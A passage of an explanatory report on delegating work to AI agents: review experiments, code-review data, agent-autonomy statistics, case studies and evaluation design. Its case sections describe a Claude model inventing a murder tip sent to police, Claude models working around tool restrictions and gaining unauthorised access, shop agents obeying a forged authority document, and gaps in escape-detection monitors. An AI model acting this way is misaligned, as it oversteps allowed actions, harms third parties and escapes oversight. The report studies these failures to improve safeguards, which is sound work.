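| Review accuracy, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | -0.07 |
| Managers who asked for another review | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility managers assigned to themselves | 51% | -9 points |
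| Responsibility managers assigned to the AI | 19% | +8 points |

Review accuracy is an F1 score, which falls when a manager misses errors or flags things that are correct. The drop of 0.07 is about 16% of the score with the "AI tool" label. Accuracy did not drop comparably when managers believed a human employee had written the documents, so the word "employee" alone does not explain the result.

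Asking for another review earned managers money if they had caught fewer than half the errors and cost them money otherwise. These managers had reviewed less well, so some of the additional requests may have been sensible. When a further review was free, 98% of managers with the "AI tool" label asked for one, compared with 45% when it could cost them money. Making escalation free may just move the checking to someone else.

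The subgroup result is less certain than an effect across the whole sample would be. If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to the subgroup, only about 60 of them saw each label. Companies also choose whether to put AI agents on their charts, so managers in the subgroup may differ from the others in ways the researchers did not measure. The pattern did not appear when the researchers divided managers by AI use, industry or company size.

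The descriptions differed in more than the label. The AI tool was new to the manager, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, which may have suggested that it had a good record. But the human employee had been there just as long, and managers did not do a worse job of checking that employee's work.

People who start calling a spreadsheet Steve may come to blame Steve for their own mistakes, says Wiles, quoted in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026). One manager told the researchers that colleagues ask why "Kevin", an AI agent, made a mistake (Krass, *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*). Wiles recommends making a named person responsible for each agent's work. This is sensible, but the experiment did not test whether it restores careful checking.

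### Instructions that invite dishonesty

The person who delegates can also misuse an arrangement. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) summarises experiments that Köbis and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. In these experiments, people asked for more dishonesty when they could give a machine a general goal or training examples than when they had to specify each action. Machines were also much more likely than human delegates to carry out fully dishonest instructions. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that tests with language-model agents supported the finding that delegation increases dishonesty.

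A manager who wants a human clerk to reject valid refund claims has to say so, and the clerk may refuse. An AI agent can be less likely to refuse, and the manager can tell it to keep refunds below 2% of sales without mentioning valid claims. The retailer could require managers to list the grounds on which the agent may deny a refund, so that a manager who wanted a dishonest policy would have to write it down. The findings on instructions make this a plausible safeguard, though the agent may still follow a dishonest rule.

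AI advice to be honest may do little to reduce lying. In *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), people reported the result of a die roll and could lie about it. Honest reports would average 3.5. People who received no advice reported 4.22 on average. AI-generated advice to be honest did not change this average, while advice to be dishonest raised it to 4.99. The experiment predates current models, which may be more persuasive in either direction.

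### From short tasks to long-running agents

Most of these experiments give people one case at a time and have an answer key. The fact-checkers learned the correct answer after judging each statement. Staff who supervise a refund agent may never find out which payments they approved were unjustified, so they have less chance to learn when to trust it. They may also become less attentive over months of seeing mostly correct decisions, which an experiment lasting under an hour cannot measure.

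The AI's role was also much simpler than an agent's. The fact-checking AI produced one probability for each statement, and its errors did not affect later statements. An agent that misreads a delivery record may email the customer, issue a payment and update the account before anyone reviews the case. The reviewer then has to find the original mistake and decide which actions to reverse.

Dividing work in advance also hides how much people would choose to delegate. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) observes that most earlier research studied AI as an adviser or predictor, not as a partner that acts on shared work. Its field experiments let AI agents edit text, select images and exchange messages with people. The paper also argues that delegating to an AI is socially easier than delegating to a colleague, because there is no relationship to protect. People may therefore hand an agent tasks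 they would hesitate to give a colleague, including ones it does badly.

These participants had no other work during the task and did not supervise several agents at once. Tomašev and colleagues say that researchers still need to establish how many agents an expert can reliably oversee. An arrangement that works when one person checks five documents in 20 minutes could fail under the review load in a real firm.

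## Evidence from deployed systems: usage data, surveys and case reports

Software companies are a good place to study that load because their systems record who wrote each code change, who approved it and when. A developer who wants to change shared code opens a pull request, which colleagues normally review before merging the change into the product. AI tools can now produce pull requests much faster than people can read them.

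### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for AI coding tools without usage limits, and by the end it attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

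He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.09. The lower figure comes from comparing the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. The rest of the growth occurred across all developers at the same time in early 2026, so it is unclear whether AI caused it. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. Two stricter methods put the average gain from adopting AI at 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate the effect because it grows with use.

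The number of reviewers did not keep up. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the pool of reviewers 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company handled most of the extra load by automating review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
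| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

Combined with the growth in volume, these shares imply that the number of pull requests with no human review rose roughly ninefold, while the number with a written human comment rose by about two thirds. People therefore did more careful reviewing in total, but it covered a much smaller part of the code.

He et al. found no sudden drop in code quality. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of pull requests. After merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same part of the code. These coarse measures miss many defects and any code that will be hard to maintain. The models may have become good enough to need less human review, or quality problems may appear after April 2026.

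The study also provides only weak evidence about the contribution of better models. Anthropic released three new models during the period, and AI users did not gain significantly more than non-users after any of them. But only 36 developers still worked without AI after the last release, and the comparison cannot detect improvements that reached both groups at once, for example through automated reviewers.

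Open-source projects show a similar decline in human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. The review rate fell below 30% among the most heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls fleet operators. However, their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, so they seem to have worked with less review all along.

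Using AI to review code may not solve the problem either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. The interviews suggest that teams adopt AI review because they have too many pull requests, but the results do not support the idea that it removes the difficulty.

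### From more code to more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's article *AI boosts worker productivity*. Downloads did not rise to match. Slow review and approval could explain why releases rose less than coding activity, and people who think delegation arrangements are decisive might cite this gap as evidence.

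But the same gap can arise because coding is only part of the work behind a release, even if review is not a bottleneck. Suppose coding is a share *s* of that work, AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. The work per release then falls to 1 − *s* + *s*/2.8 of its former level. Releases rise by 30% if this equals 1/1.3, which gives *s* = 0.36. The two figures fit a project in which coding was a little over a third of the work and the rest included review, design, testing and deciding what to build. This is only a rough check, since 180% is the top of a range and measures activity, not speed.

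Other explanations are possible. A team may put more changes into each release without releasing more often. Developers may also neglect the work that turns code into a product. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of 187,489 developers in which access to GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, raised coding activity by 5.4 percentage points and lowered project management by 10. Low demand, rather than a flawed approval process, could explain why downloads lagged.

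The company that He and colleagues studied provides some evidence that review slows work down. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They did not go through more rounds of revision, which suggests that they were waiting in a queue. The company still merged 85% of its pull requests, down from 91% earlier, because it let automated reviewers take over much of the reviewing. A firm that required human review of every change would probably have had a longer queue.

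*From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found no reliable jump in activity when open-source projects adopted AI, so some projects may not face a surge of code to review.

The published totals for coding and releases cannot show how much review matters. To find out, researchers would need to know how long finished changes wait at each stage. Better still, a company could shorten review for some randomly chosen teams and see whether they release more software.

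### How much autonomy users give their agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default for permission before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, while people who had reached 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (each running from when the agent starts work until it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

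Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee agents. New users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This resembles the contingent delegation that Aghion and Tirole described.

The figures don't establish that experience causes the change. People who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the beginning, and more cautious people may have stopped using it before then. Interruptions also don't necessarily catch mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Anthropic does not report how many errors users missed.

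The agent also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

Anthropic also argues that current models can handle more autonomy than users give them. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concludes that better models do not fully explain it. This is reasonable, but users may need weeks to discover what a new model can do, which would also smooth out its effect.

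At Anthropic, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better models could have caused both changes, so these figures cannot show that intervening less improved the results.

Anthropic examined almost a million individual actions by customers' agents outside Claude Code. It estimates that 80% came from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, or about 8,000 actions. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. If complex tasks also carry more risk, people are less involved where oversight matters most, although Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps. Claude made all these classifications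 without access to any human review that took place later in customers' own systems.

When users are asked to approve every action, they can stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Auto mode instead checks actions automatically. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that this is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it would still have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases.

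### What companies report in surveys

Surveys cover far more organisations than usage data from one company or product. For *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (2025), MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group surveyed more than 2,000 people. About 35% said their organisation had begun using agentic AI, and 76% saw it as more like a co-worker than a tool. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit.

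The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on profit in McKinsey's survey has stayed flat while models have improved a great deal. Companies may have good enough models but lack good delegation arrangements, though the flat share has other possible explanations. The survey records only whether there was any effect, so a company whose gain grew from 1% to 10% of profit would count the same in both years. Competition may also pass the gains on to customers, and companies that adopted AI recently may not have had time to profit from it.

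Some surveys go further and compare the arrangements of successful and unsuccessful companies. Such a comparison can find a strong relationship even if the arrangements do nothing. Suppose a survey covers 1,000 companies, of which 200 are well managed. Whatever their rules for AI, 65% of the well-managed companies and 30% of the others profit from it, which makes 37% overall. Well-managed companies are also more likely to write formal approval rules:

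| | Companies with approval rules | Companies without them |
|---|---|---|
| Well managed | 160 | 40 |
| Others | 160 | 640 |
| Share that profits from AI | 47.5% | 32% |

In this invented example, companies with approval rules appear to do much better, although the rules have no effect. A real survey could adjust for management quality if it measured it accurately, but few respondents would describe their own company as badly managed.

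The success of an AI project can also affect how a company oversees it. A company whose project makes money has a reason to invest in oversight, while one whose project fails may cancel it before writing any rules. When the same manager reports both the arrangement and the result, enthusiasm for AI can inflate both answers. Surveys can show which arrangements companies use, but to learn whether an arrangement works, researchers have to observe what happens when a company changes it.

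### Staged authority: an AI that prescribes acne treatment

In a medical pilot in Utah, such changes are planned in advance. The pilot began on 5 October 2026 and lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review decisions retrospectively up to the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample after that. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

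The first stage can reveal common errors but not rare ones. If physicians find no serious errors in 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be nearly 3%, and if they find none in 500, it could still be about 0.6%. Oversight also changes between the stages from approval, which can prevent a harmful prescription, to later review, which can only shorten the harm or reveal a pattern.

Detecting a problem in the final stage could take some time. Suppose the AI writes 200 prescriptions a week, 1% of them are wrong, and a physician who never misses an error checks 20. Each week, the physician would have about an 18% chance of finding a wrong prescription. On average, it would take between five and six weeks to find the first one, and in that time the AI would issue about 11 wrong prescriptions. This may be acceptable for a mild skin cream but not for a drug with dangerous side effects.

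No failures have come to light, so any judgment about what would prevent them is a prediction. A better model would probably mistake other skin conditions for acne less often. We can be more confident that the restriction to topical treatments limits the harm from any remaining errors, because this doesn't depend on how well the AI diagnoses or how carefully physicians check. The physician's approval is a less certain safeguard, since the experiments with people suggest that reviewers often accept wrong advice.

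A good safety record would not show whether the stages were necessary. Few errors could mean that the model was good or that physicians corrected it. The number of prescriptions that physicians reject in the first stage would help distinguish these explanations, especially if another physician independently checked some of the approved ones.

### An AI shop with an AI chief executive

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had an AI agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose products, set prices and dealt with customers. In the first phase, it used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling metal cubes at a loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the shop's weekly losses largely stopped.

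Among other changes, Anthropic instructed Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. This made prices higher and waiting times longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic concludes that "bureaucracy matters" and counts required procedures like this among its most useful changes.

Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval was required for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. However, refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the whole sale. Cash refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the shop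 may have become profitable despite Cash's management.

Anthropic attributes the similar blind spots of Cash and Claudius to their shared underlying model. A manager with the same weaknesses as the agent it manages, and no better information, has little to add. Anthropic had more success with Clothius, an agent that designed and sold custom clothing and other branded goods. Clothius had its own tools and a clearly separate job, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

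The shop's remaining failures could have more than one remedy:

| Failure | What a better model might have done | What a different arrangement might have done |
|---|---|---|
| Customers talked Claudius into unwise discounts | Resisted the pressure | Blocked sales below the recorded cost |
| Both agents backed a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, which US law has banned since 1958 | Recognised the legal problem | Sent unusual contracts to a person |
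| Claudius offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage | Known the wage law and its own limits | Made job offers possible only with human approval |
| Claudius accepted an unsupported claim about a staff vote and declared an employee chief executive | Asked for evidence | Let only named people change who holds authority |

The arrangements in the table are the more secure remedy where software can enforce them. A payment system can refuse a sale below cost however persuasive the customer is. The second phase had one such control: Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so a person had to check every purchase from a supplier. A rule that sends unusual contracts to a person is less reliable, because the agent first has to notice that the contract is unusual.

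The cause of the improvement in profits is much harder to judge. Anthropic upgraded the model twice, to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, while it was also adding procedures, agents and tools. For example, Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, which should prevent some losses under any model or manager. Employees also grew tired of pressing for discounts. With one shop and no comparison, nobody can say how much of the gain came from each change.

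Formal authority was also easy to fake. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system in their newsroom, the reporters showed the agents a forged board document that suspended the chief executive's power to approve decisions. Both agents accepted it, and everything became free. A more sceptical model might have refused, but the permission checks in POLIS suggest that a record of authority that customers could not alter would have been safer.

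Andon Labs has kept the hierarchical design in its later businesses. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent that directs separate agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics. At a shop in San Francisco, the company delegated the choice of staff to an agent, which hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay.

### A false police tip found two months later

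On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model was assigned to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a police site with a form for witnesses. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the site contained no description of the killer.

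Anthropic discovered the fake tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports the tip alongside other incidents in which Claude models ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool. Anthropic says all these cases had minimal effects. It describes most of them as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it should stop.

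The false tip does not fit that description well, because no restriction blocked it. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data or sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. A model with better judgment would probably still have recognised that nobody should invent evidence about a murder. This is not certain, because the test told the model to make up tasks and carry them out, and the model may not have treated the page as real.

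If Anthropic had run the test on copies of web pages, or blocked the model from submitting forms, the tip would almost certainly not have reached the police, whatever the model decided. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. The drawback is that copied pages may not show how a model behaves on real ones.

An extra instruction would have been a weaker safeguard. In a separate incident reported by Fortune, a Claude model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, reports that Claude models also filed visa forms during tests. In the experiments on written rules, the rules sometimes worked perfectly and sometimes hardly at all.

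The 72-day delay is a separate failure. A better model could have avoided it only by not sending the tip or by reporting what it had done. Otherwise, someone had to be watching the model. A monitor that alerted a person when the model submitted a form could have shortened the delay to hours, but it would have prevented the tip only if it also blocked the submission.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that looks for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gain internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. But this monitor might have missed the tip, because the model that sent it was supposed to have internet access. Designers have to decide in advance which actions are suspicious, and in this test, nobody seems to have considered that an ordinary web form could do harm.

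An earlier investigation shows that a search of old records can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts of security tests that found three cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, after it began gathering material for outside evaluators. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. This search found no other case as serious.

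In all four cases, an evaluation partner testing Claude told it that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A correct configuration would almost certainly have prevented the unauthorised access. A more careful model might have noticed that the systems were real and stopped, but Claude's instructions gave it a reason to believe they were simulated.

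Neither investigation shows how often deployed agents cause harm. There were four serious cases in 481 million transcripts, but most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access and so offered little opportunity for this kind of incident. Companies can also report only the incidents they find. If an online retailer finds no wrongful refunds in its agent's records, it needs to know how many records were checked, and whether the check could have recognised a wrongful refund, to interpret that result.

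## How to evaluate a delegation arrangement

Anthropic changed so much at once in its shop that nobody can say what stopped the losses. A company that controls both its model and its delegation arrangement can avoid this problem by planning a comparison before it changes anything. Zhu and Cai divide the working system into the model, the harness, the environment and the person or institution that delegates. The company should test all four together, because a change to any of them can change the score.

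### Defining success and writing down authority

The principal should decide what counts as success before seeing any results. For the retailer's refund agent, this means putting a price on unjustified payments, wrongful refusals, staff time, computing and delay. Violations of the agent's limits should be assessed separately, because otherwise an agent that leaks customers' addresses could pass the evaluation by keeping total costs low. The retailer can set a maximum rate of violations and compare costs only among arrangements that do not exceed it.

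The next step is to write down who may do what. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) provides two five-level scales for this. Autonomy runs from a person commanding each step to a person only monitoring. Agency, meaning what the system can see and change, runs from reasoning about supplied text to taking actions that are hard to undo, such as payments. A refund agent that pays £150 without approval is at the top of both scales. When it has to wait for approval to pay £340, its autonomy is one level lower but its agency is the same.

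An evaluator should count missed approval points separately from missed escalations, because the first are faults in the software and the second are mistakes by the agent.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, propose publishing a "harness card" with every test result. The card lists permissions, approval points, limits on side effects, tools, budgets and retry rules. A company can later use the cards to check whether two tests differed in anything besides the intended change.

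### Choosing a baseline at equal cost

The baseline should be the simplest arrangement the principal could realistically use. For a team of agents, the baseline is one agent with the same tools and computing budget. For human approval, the evaluator needs both the agent alone and staff alone as baselines.

A comparison at equal cost has to count everything an arrangement uses, including a reviewer's tokens, repeated attempts and staff time. Suppose an agent solves half its tasks and adding a reviewer would double the cost. For the same money, the agent could try each task twice. If the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed on 75% of tasks. The extra attempt helps only if a test or a person can pick out the right answer. Attempts at the same hard task also tend to fail together, so the evaluator has to run this baseline to measure its success rate. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's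 audit, many of the teams' reported advantages disappeared when compared with this baseline.

A limit on the number of steps does not guarantee equal cost, because one step may involve several calls to a model. If the evaluator cannot match the costs, they should report success at several levels of spending.

### Varying the model and the arrangement separately

Zhang and colleagues recommend testing at least two models under at least two harnesses, with the same tasks, environment, scoring and stopping rules. Researchers call this a factorial design. For example, a company could test a weak and a strong model, each with and without a reviewer, on 200 tasks per combination, with the same budget per task for all four combinations.

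| | Alone | With a reviewer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 40% | 55% | 47.5% |
| Strong model | 80% | 78% | 79% |
| Average | 60% | 66.5% | |

Three quantities summarise the table:

- model effect = 79 − 47.5 = 31.5 points
- arrangement effect = 66.5 − 60 = 6.5 points
- interaction = (78 − 80) − (55 − 40) = −17 points

Adding the reviewer raises the weak model's score by 15 points and lowers the strong model's by 2. The arrangement effect is the average of these changes, 6.5 points, which describes neither model well. The interaction is the difference between the two changes, 17 points.

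The 2-point drop could easily be due to chance. If each combination has its own random sample of tasks, the standard error of the difference is √(0.80 × 0.20/200 + 0.78 × 0.22/200), or about 4 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 6, so the company cannot tell from this test whether the reviewer helps or harms the strong model. The interaction is nearly three times its standard error of 6.4 points, so the company has good evidence that the reviewer helps the weak model more than the strong one.

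Using the same 200 tasks for every combination usually gives a more precise comparison than using separate samples. Suppose the reviewer corrects 6 of the strong model's wrong answers and changes 10 right ones to wrong. The drop is still 2 points, but its standard error falls to about 2 points. With separate samples, the company would need about 6,500 tasks per combination to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point drop.

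An agent's score also varies when it repeats the same tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that success rates from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across 60,000 attempts to repair software. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that an evaluator typically needs about nine runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point one. Reporting only the best run would make this variation look like an improvement.

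*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* also recommends reporting how often at least one of several attempts succeeds and how often all of them do. If each attempt has an independent 80% chance of success, at least one of three succeeds 99% of the time, but all three succeed only 51% of the time. The 99% figure matters to a developer who can test three programs and keep one that works, while the 51% figure matters more to a retailer that wants to treat identical claims alike.

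### Why the range of options decides which matters more

In a table like the one above, if both effects are positive, the model effect is larger exactly when the strong model alone beats the weak model with a reviewer. Here the strong model alone scores 80% and the weak model with a reviewer scores 55%, so the model effect is larger. If the company replaces the weak model with one that scores 70% alone and 82% with a reviewer, the model effect falls to 3 points and the arrangement effect is 5. The arrangement now appears to matter more, even though the strong model and the reviewer have not changed.

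Real experiments show the same dependence. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 software repairs under three harnesses, the most elaborate of which checked its work and recovered from errors. Changing the harness moved each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model under a fixed harness moved the score by only 2.5 to 5. But the researchers chose models with similar scores on a public leaderboard, and the simplest harness did not retry after a failure. They claim only that harnesses often matter more than models when the tasks are long and the models have comparable ability.

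*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested five open-weight models under five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12% and differences between repeated runs for 18%. On one set of tasks, which required finding facts in long patient histories, changing the harness produced 0.64 times as much variance as changing the model when the analysis included all five models, but 1.45 times as much when it included only three.

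Results from a larger sample depend less on any one model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) covered 54 models and found that leaving out any one of them barely changed the breakdown of the variation. But a large sample can include many models that a particular buyer would never consider. The shares credited to the model and to the agent's design also depend on statistical assumptions about which factors interact, so *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) compares eight ways of modelling an agent's success.

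None of these figures directly measures the effect of decision rights, because a harness also includes memory, tool formats and time limits, which have little to do with who may decide. To learn whether a right of approval is worth having, a company has to change that right while keeping the rest of the harness fixed. It should then compare the gain with that from spending the same money on a better model.

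### Recording the process as well as the result

Agents can get the same score through different failures, such as running out of time or giving wrong answers, and these need different remedies. In Wang and colleagues' tests of clinical calculation and searches of patient histories, the harnesses differed mainly in how often the agent delivered any answer. For one model, this rate varied by up to 54 percentage points. On questions that the agent answered under every harness, average scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

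In a separate test, Wang and colleagues removed a planning tool from an agent that used Qwen3.6. The agent's average score on clinical calculations hardly changed, but it failed to produce the required output in 47 of 96 attempts, up from 24.

The evaluator should save each proposal, the reviewer's verdict, the agent's response and the final action, along with the time and computing each step used. The evaluator can then measure how errors grow between agents and check whether an evidence gate suits the mix of proposals, whether senior agents carry out their duties and how agents recover after a refusal.

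### Separating competence from delivered quality

A good final result may reflect a good agent or a diligent reviewer. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, therefore recommends keeping separate records of how often the delegate is right before correction and how often the whole system is right afterwards. If reviewers check a random share of the work, the two are related as follows:

delivered quality = competence + (1 − competence) × share of errors caught × share of work checked

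Suppose a refund agent is right 70% of the time, and staff check half its decisions and correct every error they see. Delivered quality, the share of final decisions that are right, is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.50, or 85%. If the agent's accuracy then falls to 60% but staff check three quarters of its decisions, delivered quality rises to 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.75, or 90%.

A manager who sees only the second figure might conclude that the agent has improved and so reduce the checks. If staff went back to checking half the decisions, delivered quality would fall to 80%. Azevedo calls this "masking". In his simulations, a rule that relied on delivered quality gave agents 36% too much authority.

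Rearranging the formula gives the share of work that staff must check to reach a target. If the agent is right 60% of the time and reviewers catch every error, staff must check (0.85 − 0.60)/0.40, or 62.5%, of the work to reach a target of 85%. If the agent is right half the time and reviewers catch 65% of errors, the required share is 108%. Checking all the work would still miss the target, so the retailer needs a better agent, better reviewers or an easier task.

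The agent's competence is harder to measure than delivered quality, because corrections can overwrite its original decisions. The retailer can save every proposal before review and have an expert check a random sample. Checking only the cases that staff choose to review would bias the estimate. For example, if 50 of 1,000 refunds are wrong and staff review 100 suspicious ones that include 30 of the errors, the agent's error rate is 30% in the reviewed cases but 5% overall.

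Azevedo's evidence comes from simulations and a partly reconstructed software workflow. In the simulations, reviewers always catch the same share of errors, but real reviewers may catch a smaller share as their workload grows. The retailer can measure its reviewers' catch rate by adding known errors to the cases they review.

### Comparing actions with recorded decision rights

An agent can complete its task and still exceed its authority. To detect this, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, compare what agents did with the limits and permissions that applied to them. For each risk, the researchers specify an operation, a rule that must still hold afterwards and the evidence that would show a breach. In one test, several customer-service agents could each pay compensation within their own limit, but their combined payments to any one customer were not supposed to exceed a shared cap.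 A program checked the record of payments against the cap.

Ma and colleagues record six things about each run:

- whether the workflow made the failure possible
- whether an intermediate step went wrong
- whether the agents' interaction led to a breach of the rule
- whether the breach affected the final decision or reached an outsider
- whether a later step stopped it
- whether the agents completed their legitimate task

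They tested ten models in each of five simulated workplaces. The results for four of the rules were:

| Rule | Runs with a breach |
|---|---|
| Total compensation stays within the shared cap | 47 of 60 |
| People receive only information they are allowed to see | 70 of 90 |
| The final email reports correctly whether a discount has approval | 38 of 150 |
| A contract goes to the reviewer who has the relevant policy | 149 of 240 |

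In the second test, an agent passed a person's request to a specialist agent with wider access to records. The specialist could ask what that person was allowed to see, but it never did in 90 runs. These rates do not measure how often such breaches happen in real companies, because the researchers designed the workplaces to make breaches possible and had an AI model play an opportunistic customer in the compensation test.

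The researchers also used the recorded breaches to repair the workflows. One AI agent looked for the step where a rule failed, a second changed the workflow, and a third reviewed the change before a new test. In one repair, the system was changed to pass along the original requester's permissions with each delegated request. The specialist then disclosed nothing forbidden in 20 new runs and still responded to the request every time. However, zero breaches in 20 runs is compatible with a true breach rate of up to 14%, and the retests used only one model. Across all five workplaces, the original failure recurred in 3 of 100 runs, but new audits reported 30 other actual or possible problems. A retest should therefore check for other problems as well as the fault the repair was meant to fix.

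### Testing under changed conditions

An arrangement that works in a quiet week may fail in a busy period. When Ma and colleagues put agents under more pressure to perform, the agents paid more compensation and checked the payment history less often. In the contract test, removing time pressure reduced routing errors more than any other change. The model that was safest in one workplace was often not the safest in another, so a company should repeat its tests when it changes models.

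The retailer could test its refund agent with missing delivery records, a slow approver, a reworded rule and customers who split one claim into several. Changing one condition at a time shows which one causes a failure. The retailer should then test likely combinations, such as a slow approver during a busy period, and hold some conditions back until the design is final so that nobody can tune the arrangement to them.

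The test conditions also have to trigger the safeguard being tested. Wang and colleagues tested whether summarising an agent's history helps on long tasks, but under normal settings agents summarised in only 2% to 5% of attempts, so the researchers reduced the amount of text the model could process at once. Under this tighter limit, turning summaries off lowered Qwen3.6's success rate on web tasks by 39 points. Similarly, a test in which the refund agent makes no mistakes cannot show whether its supervisor would notice one.

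### Widening and narrowing authority

An evaluation before launch only supports an initial level of authority. The principal can then adjust that level with Bayes' rule, which combines earlier beliefs with new evidence. Suppose the retailer will raise its agent's payment limit once it is 95% sure that the error rate is below 2%. If it starts by treating every error rate as equally likely, it needs 148 correct refunds in a row. If one refund is wrong, it needs 235 refunds in total, including the wrong one. This assumes that the retailer learns the true outcome of each case and that the new, larger claims are no harder to judge than the old ones.

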